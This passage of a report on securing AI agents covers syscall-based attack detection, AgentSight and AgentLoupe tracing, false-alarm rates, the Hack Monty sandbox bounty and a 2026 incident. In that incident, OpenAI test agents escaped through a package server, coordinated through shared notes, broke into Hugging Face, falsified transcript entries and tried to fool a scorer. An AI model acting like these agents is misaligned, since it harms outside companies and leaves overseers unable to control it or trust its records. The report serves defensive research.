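|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking credentials through a log file | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Planting a reference in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
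| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The theft through a log file never appears in the transcript, but it leaves a clear pattern of file operations. The planted reference changes only what the agent reads and writes as text, so its system calls look ordinary. Combining the evidence gave the best average score for 11 of the 12 kinds of attack.

The detectors in this table could learn from attacks of the same kind, and most scored lower on unfamiliar families of attack. One detector also did poorly with different agent software because it relied on the number of temporary files, which depended on the software and had little to do with the attacks. Falco's default rules scored only 0.57, close to guessing, because they were written for servers, where starting a shell is much more unusual than it is in a coding agent.

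Sometimes more detail about an operation doesn't help distinguish an attack from normal use. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, studied attacks that change an agent's own memory, instructions or settings. In 21 successful attacks, the records identified the changed file and showed that the agent had changed it, but they showed exactly the same for 21 matching runs without an attack. An agent may write to the same file in the same way whether it is saving a useful note or an attacker's instruction.

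### AgentSight

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, tried to connect system calls to the messages that led to them. Most agents exchange encrypted messages with a remote model. AgentSight attaches an eBPF program to the encryption library in the agent's process, where it can copy each message before encryption or after decryption. Other eBPF programs record the agent's processes, files and connections. The developer doesn't have to change the agent.

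AgentSight then combines the two streams:

1. It builds a tree of every process that the agent started, directly or indirectly, and discards events from other processes.
2. It links a model's reply to system calls that follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. It looks for filenames, web addresses and commands that appear in both the reply and the calls.
4. It gives the combined record to a second language model, which looks for actions that don't fit the task.

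In the analyst's case, the combined record would show the request for a summary, the hidden text from the spreadsheet, the program the model wrote in response, and the opening of the credential file. This record is much easier to interpret than the `openat` line alone.

Zheng and colleagues timed three tasks in Claude Code with and without AgentSight. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for understanding a code project, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. They ran each task only three times. The 4.9% increase was 1.1 seconds, which could easily come from variation in how quickly the remote model replied.

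The AgentSight paper also describes three cases. In the first, instructions hidden on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. In the second case, AgentSight found an agent that kept repeating a failed web search. In the third, six coding agents working together sometimes delayed each other by locking the same files.

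These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms. An attacker could also manipulate the second model, because its input includes text that the attacker wrote. And if an agent encrypts its messages with a library that AgentSight doesn't monitor, the record will contain only the system calls.

### Actions that happen later

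AgentSight's time limit and process tree cause a problem when an attack is delayed. If a compromised agent writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later, the computer's scheduler starts the script, so the new process isn't in the agent's tree and the model's reply is far outside the time window.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by attaching labels to files and network connections as well as processes. Each new prompt gets a number. When the agent acts on the prompt, its process and any file it writes are labelled with that number. Any process that later opens the file gets the number too, regardless of what started that process.

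In one test, AgentLoupe traced the scheduled script's network connection back to the exchange that had created the script. It also traced a harmful command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a file. AgentLoupe increased the running time of three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, somewhat more than AgentSight did in the same tests.

Labels can spread too far. If the agent edits a settings file that many programs read, all of them could receive its label, even if the edit didn't change what they did. AgentLoupe starts a new label for each prompt to limit this, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones.

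The system by Cui and colleagues also tracks files from one process to another, but doesn't read the model's messages. It can be used to answer the narrower question of which agent a file came from, without storing anyone's prompts. In their tests, it added 0.2% to 3.5% to running times.

Other projects include the agents in the record. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) builds a graph that connects tool requests and messages between agents to processes and files. *ExecWeave* (2026) explains why system calls alone can't supply this information. Two agents may share one process, so the kernel can't distinguish them, and a tool may run on another company's servers, where a local sensor records nothing.

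### Learned sequences of calls

Writing a rule for every suspicious action is laborious. In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed learning a program's normal behaviour from short sequences of its system calls. Suppose a program's normal runs contain this series:

```text
openat, read, read, close, write
```

With sequences of three calls, a detector would learn `openat, read, read`, then `read, read, close`, then `read, close, write`. If a later run contained `read, connect, sendto`, the detector would flag it, even though nobody had written a rule about connections. The method's main weakness is that an attacker who knows the normal sequences can try to build an attack from them.

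Agents pose a more basic problem because they write a new program for each task, so they have no stable normal behaviour for a detector to learn. Chen and colleagues tested a detector of this type, STIDE, using sequences of six calls. It flagged all 55 attacks, but also 58 of 60 ordinary runs. It flagged most of the ordinary runs even when the agent hadn't changed its own memory or settings, because they contained unfamiliar sequences.

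### A path that changes after the check

A sensor that records a path may record the wrong one. Tal Garfinkel described this problem in 2003 in a study of tools that monitor system calls. A ptrace monitor, unlike a seccomp filter, can read the path that an `openat` call points to, but the kernel reads it again later:

1. The program asks to open the path at a certain address.
2. The monitor reads the address, finds `budget.csv` and allows the call.
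3. Another thread of the same program changes the text at that address.
4. The kernel reads the new text and opens a different file.

The monitor's check was correct at the time, and its log would list the harmless path. Redirecting a symbolic link at the same moment would have a similar effect, a problem that Monty's mounts avoid.

The remedy is to check or record the file that the kernel has found. Landlock works at this point, and some eBPF sensors can too. Cui and colleagues record reads and writes only after they succeed, which keeps operations that never took place out of the record. However, a sensor that records only successes would omit the refused attempts that make a sandbox's records useful.

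### Ten real alarms in a thousand

Even an accurate detector can overwhelm its users with false alarms when harmful programs are rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection around 2000. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent programs, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms and about 10 correct ones.

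```text
real alerts:   10 × 0.99        =     9.9
false alerts:  999,990 × 0.001  ≈ 1,000
share real:    9.9 / 1,009.9    ≈     1%
```

The company gets about 1,010 alerts, and about 10 of them are real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take 168 hours, or about a month of one person's work. After a few hundred false alarms in a row, that person may stop looking carefully.

Catching more attacks barely changes the share of alerts that are real, because finding all 10 would add only 0.1 real alerts on average. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but for half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless runs.

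Published detectors for agents are still far from that. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Falco flagged 43 of 55 attacks and 21 of 60 ordinary runs. At that rate, a million ordinary runs would produce 350,000 false alerts. The most selective detectors wrongly flagged 3 of the 60 ordinary runs, or 50,000 in a million, but could evaluate only 23 of the 55 attacks. These projections are rough because the ordinary runs were not a random sample of what agents do, and more than half of them changed the agent's own files.

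The rules that Bühler and colleagues tested did better, detecting four of five kinds of attack with no false alarms in 50 runs. But 50 runs are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs has about an 8% chance of flagging none of 50.

The ratio also improves if the detector checks a group of runs in which attacks are more common. The company could check only programs that read files from outsiders and also have access to a credential or the network. If that left 10,000 runs, including all 10 harmful ones, the same detector would raise about 10 real alerts and 10 false ones. The share of real alerts would also rise if one attack reached many runs at once. If a poisoned spreadsheet compromised 1,000 of the million runs, about half of the alerts would be real.

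A second check can reduce the false alarms further if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a reviewer program keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones. The original 1,010 alerts would fall to about 19, of which 9 are real. The improvement would be much smaller if both checks flagged the same oddities, such as unusual installation scripts.

A narrow sandbox policy is probably the most practical help. On an unrestricted laptop, programs make network connections all the time. Under the policy for the analyst's price comparison, a program has no reason to contact anything except the purchasing service, so any other attempt deserves attention. Some alarms will still be false, such as when a library checks for updates at startup.

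*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gives a small example of the review work an audit can create. The benchmark tests whether models can edit other neural networks, and an automated audit looks for forbidden shortcuts and attempts to get out of the sandbox. The audit flagged 39 of 312 runs. Nobody had reviewed any of the 39 when the results were published, so it wasn't clear how many had broken the rules.

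### Recording, alerting and blocking

The same event can lead to a line in a log, an alert or a refusal. A mistake has different consequences in each case.

| Response | If it matches a harmless action | If it misses a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Uses some storage | Leaves no evidence |
| Alerting | Wastes somebody's time | Nobody looks until something else goes wrong |
| Blocking | Can make the task fail | The action goes ahead |

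Recording can therefore be broad, but alerting has to be selective, and blocking needs a rule that people can apply without guessing at the program's purpose. "This job can't open the credential file" is a workable rule, while "This job can't save harmful notes" would require that kind of guess. Even a clear rule can block legitimate work. When Chen and colleagues made an agent's memory file unchangeable, this stopped all six kinds of modification they tried, but also a legitimate update.

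Dower argues that against intruders, detection is "significantly more important than early prevention", because blocking drives attackers towards methods that are harder to detect. This argument is reasonable for an intruder who spends weeks inside a company's network, but weak for the theft of the analyst's key, because in the invented record the program sends data 74 milliseconds after opening the credential file. At that point, AgentSight might still be matching calls to messages, and its second model wouldn't have started its analysis.

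An eBPF sensor can act faster because it runs inside the kernel. But even if it kills a process, an operation that has already begun may still finish. Reliably preventing the theft requires blocking the request before the kernel opens the file or sends the data.

*AgentKernel* (2026) combines the two levels. Before a tool starts, its software examines the agent's request and the origin of the data, lists the operations the tool should need, and installs that list in the kernel through eBPF. The paper claims that even a malicious tool can't exceed the list. Even if this is right, the protection depends on how good the list is, and a prompt injection that resembled a normal request could lead the software to allow too much.

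### What records are worth after an incident

Suppose no alert fired on the day of the analyst's job, and three weeks later her company learns that someone has used her key. If the company kept the records, it can find which run opened the credential file and when data left. It can then cancel the right key, look for process 413 and trace the problem to the supplier's spreadsheet.

Once the company knows that `203.0.113.20` belongs to an attacker, it can also search its records for every other run that contacted that address or opened the same spreadsheet. Nobody could have written a rule for this in advance. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion also relied on logs to work out what the agents had done.

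Records also help with repairs. Chen and colleagues restored corrupted agent files in all eight attacks they tested, using backups that the agent couldn't reach. But somebody has to choose a backup from before the attack, and restoring one that is older than necessary loses legitimate work. A record of who changed which file, and when, makes that choice easier.

A company can do any of this only if it has kept the records. The sessions that King and colleagues collected averaged about 3,500 recorded events, of only 15 kinds. A million such sessions would produce 3.5 billion events, or about 700 gigabytes at 200 bytes per event. Many companies can afford to store that much, but recording every system call would take much more storage.

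It is harder to prove that something did not happen. A log with no line about the credential file is good evidence that the file was not accessed only if the sensor was running, covered that kind of call and lost no records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing logs as normal for agents that work across several companies' systems.

A log protected against later changes can still be missing entries. In a hash chain, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. But if the agent's software never writes an entry, the chain stays intact. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

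*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and that the organisations using the agent protect those logs from tampering. For the analyst's company, this means sending the records to another machine as the program runs, under an account that the agent can't use. The company also needs to restrict who can read the log, because a log that includes decrypted prompts, as AgentSight's does, may contain the supplier's whole spreadsheet and everything the analyst told the agent about it.

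## What can outside testing and audits establish?

The company that runs an agent usually also writes its sandbox policy and keeps its records. Customers can seldom inspect either, so they depend on evidence from outside testers and auditors. These outsiders differ in what they can see, who pays them and how much they publish.

| Evidence | What the outsiders see | Who usually pays | What becomes public |
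|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code audit | The code of one version, often with help from its developers | The developer, or a foundation that supports the project | A report, if the client agrees |
| Public bounty | A running target, and its code if that is open | The developer and sponsors, mostly for successful attacks | The rules, the winners and usually the flaw, after a fix |
| Test by an institute | Models that developers provide and test systems that the institute builds | The institute, from public money or donations | Methods and results, sometimes with parts withheld |
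| Investigation after an incident | The logs and staff that the affected companies share | The company or the investigators | A report, often after the company has removed secrets |

### Audits of sandbox components

An auditor who reads a sandbox's code can find a mistake before an attacker does. In 2024, the eBPF Foundation hired NCC Group to review the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. NCC Group found that the verifier could lose track of how the values in two registers were related and then accept a program that accessed memory outside its bounds. Linux developers fixed the error, and the foundation published the review.

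An audit covers only the version of the code that the auditors read. Cure53, a German security company, audited runc, the program that creates Docker's containers, and the project publishes the full report alongside its code. The audit could not have found CVE-2024-21626, a runc flaw that exposed a host folder to new containers, because the flaw entered the code later, in version 1.0.0-rc93.

A review of runc doesn't cover the kernel beneath it or the folders a developer attaches to a container. If a vendor advertises that its sandbox "has been audited", a customer needs to know which component and version the auditors examined, and whether the vendor has fixed what they found.

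### Tests by institutes

AI security institutes mostly test models. The UK's AI Security Institute helped build SandboxEscapeBench, in which models try to escape deliberately weakened containers. Such a test can show that a model can exploit a certain kind of weakness, but the result can't be used to certify a product whose container has different weaknesses or no known ones.

A failed escape attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, as the benchmark's second round showed. The institute chooses its own questions and doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but it often needs the developer to give it access to unreleased models.

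### Hack Monty

In April 2026, Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could break out of Monty, which it ran on a public server with no other sandbox around it. The company hid one secret in a file and another in an environment variable, and anyone could submit Python programs that tried to read them. Monty was still labelled "experimental", and Pydantic wanted to find out whether it could remove that label.

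The first people to claim success had not escaped the sandbox. The server gave programs a fake file system that mistakenly kept files between requests. Someone wrote a file with the same path as the secret, and several others read it and thought they had won. Monty's developer blamed his own file-access interface, which he had designed so badly that he misused it himself. The mistake would have been serious in a real product, because one customer's program could have read another's files.

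The real escape came less than 48 hours after the launch. Owen Kwan of Veria Labs got his own machine code to run on the server and read the environment variable, which earned him the $5,000. Stanislav Fort of AISLE received $300 for a weakness in the server's virtual file system that didn't expose the secrets. Pydantic counted almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses, and 65 submissions to the bounty form.

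#### The flaw and its repair

Hewitt (2026), in *Hack Monty*, explained the flaw on 7 May. Monty is written in Rust, whose compiler normally rejects code that could misuse memory. Programmers can mark a section as `unsafe` to do things the compiler can't check, but they must then make sure the code is correct. Monty's developers used a few such sections because the safe alternatives would have made the interpreter slower and more complicated.

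One of these sections relied on an object staying in memory while an operation was using it. A separate part of Monty, the garbage collector, frees objects that a program no longer needs. It starts from a list of objects known to be in use, follows their references and frees everything it can't reach. The list was incomplete, so the collector could free an object that an operation was still using. An attacker could then put their own data in its place. Security researchers call this kind of flaw a use-after-free.

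Neither mistake would have been as serious alone. Pydantic expects that the collector's mistake would have crashed Monty or produced wrong results if there had been no unsafe section. The assumption behind the unsafe section failed only because of the collector's mistake.

Pydantic's developers had followed good practice by writing down the assumptions behind each unsafe section and testing the code with Miri, a tool that looks for memory errors in Rust programs. But their written assumptions didn't allow for a faulty collector. A reviewer who read only the unsafe section could have found it convincing.

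Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw by adding the missing objects to the collector's list. Pydantic also reviewed the other unsafe sections again and said it was confident that no memory-safety problems remained. It acknowledged that the collector's design still didn't prevent someone from leaving an object off the list, so a future change to Monty could introduce a similar mistake.

#### One success in 1.5 million requests

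Pydantic called the discovery of a single flaw after more than a million attacks "a testament to the design choices" in Monty. It is tempting to go further and treat the numbers as a success rate:

```text
1 / 1,500,000  ≈  0.00007%
```

Treating this as the risk of each attack would give a person who sent 100 malicious programs about a 0.007% chance of escaping, which is far too low for anyone with a working method. Once Kwan had one, he could expect it to succeed nearly every time on an unpatched version, as could anyone he gave it to. A person without the method had almost no chance of escaping, so an average across both groups does not describe the risk from either.

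The 1.5 million requests are also a poor count of attempts. Pydantic's own example request added one and one. A program that paused to call a host function needed more than one request, and automated tools could send thousands of slight variations on an unworkable idea. A skilled person who spent two days reading the source code might add only a few requests.

The time to the first escape is more informative. With a $5,000 prize on offer, someone found a way out within two days. This is only one observation, so a company can't use it to predict how long the next version would last. But it would have been a good reason not to rely on Monty 0.0.15 alone to protect valuable secrets from hostile code.

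#### Rounds two and three

Colvin (2026), in *Hack Monty 2*, announced a second round on 30 May with a prize of $10,000. He conceded that 1.5 million requests had not covered every possible attack. Prefect and Hugging Face, which both use Monty in their products, helped pay for the prize. Prefect said it was interested because its software runs Monty inside the host application, so an escape would compromise the host.

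According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped the sandbox or read either secret in the second round, but participants reported crashes, problems with resource limits and differences from ordinary Python.

This is better evidence than an untested claim of security. The target was public for about two months, its source code was open, and the first round had shown people where to look, but Pydantic hasn't published how many skilled people took part or how long they spent.

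Prize size affects who takes part. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the contest's organisers paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws in May 2026, an average of about $27,600 each. Those flaws were in widely used business software, so they were probably worth more to a buyer than a flaw in a young Python interpreter. But a researcher with limited time could have earned more elsewhere than in Pydantic's contest. Pydantic also let participants in the first two rounds watch each other's requests, which helps people learn but would deter anyone who wanted to keep a method secret.

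By August, Pydantic had moved Monty into the separate worker processes it now uses, and had built a server that runs Monty on a different machine from the application. An attacker who escaped from Monty on that server would control that machine, but not the one with the application's code and keys.

Round three used this server and ran through the rest of August, with a prize of up to $20,000. Pydantic's *Hack Monty* gave each connection its own worker, with 10 megabytes of memory, 5 seconds of execution time and no second sandbox around the worker. Pydantic also offered to pay people who got out of a mounted directory or crashed the server. The company planned to release version 1 of Monty afterwards.

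Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, the product page for a hosted version of Monty, lists the bounty under the heading "Tested in public" and notes that the final round ran through August. The page gives no results, so customers can't tell from it whether any attack on Monty succeeded.

All three rounds tested the interpreter and the server that Pydantic had set up. They didn't test the host functions that other developers write, so the results don't show whether a `read_file` function that a company wrote for its agent is safe.

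### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A bounty invites people to attack a sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked one without being asked to, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to write a working attack on a program with a known flaw. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol.

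The agents worked in separate containers without direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package server made by the company JFrog, which OpenAI ran inside its research network. OpenAI traces the problem back through more than two months of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for each other on the package server |
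| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the server to get internet access, and an OpenAI team observes some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights on the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds the takeover, shuts down the affected server and blocks the routes it knows about |
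| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a flaw that nobody had known about |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

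At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production machines that processed datasets. They also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets.

#### Who noticed

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It uses language models to sort through its security records, and a combination of signals from them exposed the attack. Much of the activity took place over a weekend. Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the earlier alerts were slower.

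OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face intrusion partly by chance. The alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the staff who received it had no reason to think Hugging Face was affected. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already cancelled two of them after an intrusion into its systems (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

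By then, a week had passed since the agents' last successful actions at Hugging Face. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to act, in May, June and early July. In each case, somebody saw part of what the agents were doing, but the managers responsible for detecting incidents didn't realise that the agents were cooperating.

### What the logs revealed

Hugging Face had an unusually good record of the intrusion because the agents had used a code sandbox on an outside service and left their logs there. A more careful attacker might have left no such logs. According to a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, including 7,677 actions on 11 July.

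Hugging Face also needed a language model to read the attack records. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours work that it estimates would usually take days.

The logs showed much of what happened but not who was responsible. In its announcement of 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it still didn't know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI had to supply that information.

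The agents' reasons were also hard to infer from the logs. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI likewise described them as cheating by looking for answers online. The outside investigators who read the agents' reasoning instead thought that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers the scorer expected, but they wrongly believed that it would also check how they had obtained them.

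This difference affects what a developer should fix. Hiding the answers better might have prevented the attack if its goal was to obtain them, but would have done little if the goal was to deceive the scorer.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. In six days on OpenAI's premises, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

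Outside investigators can easily receive incomplete evidence. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, they checked how much the transcripts covered by taking a random sample of messages and looking for the agent that had written each one. They found that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of it.

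OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the messages. That is plausible, but one unexplained message in a sample of 100 is also consistent with a true figure slightly below 95%.

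The larger set changed the numbers. It also let the investigators work out how agents had organised large joint projects and discover that agents had falsified some of the records.

#### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries in which an agent appeared to run one command while something else happened. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

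OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither report states whether they do. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they had no opportunity to question this claim.

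The copy of the messages had a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to its systems to change old messages fairly easily. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the record in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out.

The investigators also had far too much to read because most of the transcripts were extremely long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including one that left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have detected it.

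#### What the investigation left out

For someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's sandbox was well built, the agreed scope is the main limitation. It covered the agents' actions, reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the following:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective;
- how far the agents had got into the affected systems;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
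- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The investigators couldn't run the research model either, because OpenAI had withdrawn and encrypted it. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but couldn't retrieve it themselves.

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's sandbox comes from OpenAI itself. The company reports that, in early experiments, agents attacked outside systems less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions it uses in its products. That may be right, but the outside investigation didn't cover it. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike answers to OpenAI as its client, and the public can't judge its work from OpenAI's summary.

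METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could add a statement at the top if it removed anything important that the text didn't mention. They wrote that OpenAI had made no such removals. They also worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and admitted that this had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

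A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates air crashes. The commenter suggested that laws should require this after sufficiently serious incidents. The comparison is good because an airline can't decide which questions crash investigators may ask. But the voluntary arrangement produced results within weeks, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they pointed out gaps. METR itself has called for deeper investigations into the causes of such behaviour and expects they could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

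### A badly built sandbox, or models that outgrew it?

The chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. He has a commercial interest in that view, but OpenAI's report contains a lot of evidence for it.

Many separate agents shared one package server and one set of credentials for it, and they could see traces of each other's work there. Staff allowed a test to continue after an alert, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the server. On 19 July, agents broke out of a container using a publicly known Linux kernel flaw. Once OpenAI understood the incident, it required a microVM for every research job of this kind, blocked outgoing connections and later removed the package server from that environment,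 all precautions that were available before July.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also describes the main lessons as old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code and limiting credentials, and the attacker's speed and independence as new.

The first argument for the other reading is that the agents could find new flaws. On 5 and 6 July the company blocked the routes it knew about, and by 8 July agents had found another. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Installing updates promptly can't protect a server from a flaw that its makers haven't discovered.

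The number of agents also mattered, because an ordinary sandbox policy is designed around what one program might do. Here, hundreds of agents shared discoveries, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. The agents also got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a working company with its own security team. A bad sandbox at OpenAI can explain how they reached the internet, but not how they broke into those systems.

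The two readings are compatible, and the details suggest how. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container. It then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked its direct connections. The agent got out by exploiting the package server, which the policy allowed it to contact and which had wider network access than the agent did.

The strength of the container probably mattered less than the decision to connect it to a large, complicated server that many agents could write to. Such connections become more dangerous as models become more capable, because the models are more likely to find a flaw in the server that lets them escape. A simpler design, such as a read-only copy of approved packages for each job, would have given the agents less to attack and no obvious place to leave messages. It would also have been less convenient for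 the researchers, because their agents sometimes needed packages that nobody had predicted.

To help settle how much the design contributed, researchers could run the same models on the same tasks in a sandbox without shared services and count the escapes. Outsiders can't run that test because OpenAI has, understandably, locked away the research model responsible for most of the attack.

### Can sandboxes be scored on a common scale?

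A common scale would help customers compare products that all claim to have a sandbox. Coder's chief executive found that most published security frameworks list threats or assess how an organisation manages risk, rather than score individual sandboxes. The closest match he found was the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a community project published in March 2026.

The taxonomy divides protection into seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and records. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4.

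| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | A program that runs with all its user's rights |
| 1 | The program has to cooperate | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software outside the program enforces the limit, but an operator can change it | A proxy that is the only permitted way out |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and the program can't undo it | Landlock or seccomp |
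| 4 | The protected thing is absent from the sandbox | A microVM with no network device |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely each layer can be adjusted. The project has scored 26 products and provides a program that checks some of the claims from inside a sandbox.

The scale is useful for exposing vague claims. When Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's test environment from its public statements, he couldn't give a number for separation from the host, which OpenAI had described only as "highly isolated". He found nothing about resource limits or files. He scored the network 2, and credentials and control over actions 0 or 1 each. OpenAI has since supplied some of the missing facts in its August report, including its use of containers and shared credentials.

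His attempt also reveals a problem with the scores. Under the taxonomy's rules, a sandbox counts as addressing the risk of data theft if its layers for files, network and credentials all score at least 2. OpenAI's network layer would have met that requirement, even though agents got through it. The sandbox as a whole would have failed because of its low score for credentials, but a company that fixed only its credentials could have passed with the same vulnerable server.

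For a combination of products, the taxonomy takes the highest score at each layer, so a product with strong file limits and another with strong network limits together score high on both. The combined score is fair only if both products confine the same processes. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, applies to shell commands but not to the agent's own file tools, so its file score shouldn't count for everything the agent does.

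The chief executive also notes that no layer covers what happens after a sandbox fails, such as how quickly the company can stop the agent and cancel its credentials. Another gap the chief executive identifies is that the score for records does not include how long a warning takes to reach a person. A fast warning alone would not have been enough at OpenAI, where staff received the alert of 27 June, investigated it and let the test continue.

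The scores also need checking, because nearly all of them come from product documentation rather than hands-on tests, as Coder's chief executive notes. The project's checking program would improve on that, because it can test whether a sandbox actually blocks a file or connection. But it doesn't test whether an attacker can get around the block. Monty gives a program no direct access to files, the network or environment variables, so it would probably have done very well on such a check in April 2026, less than 48 hours before Kwan read the secret.
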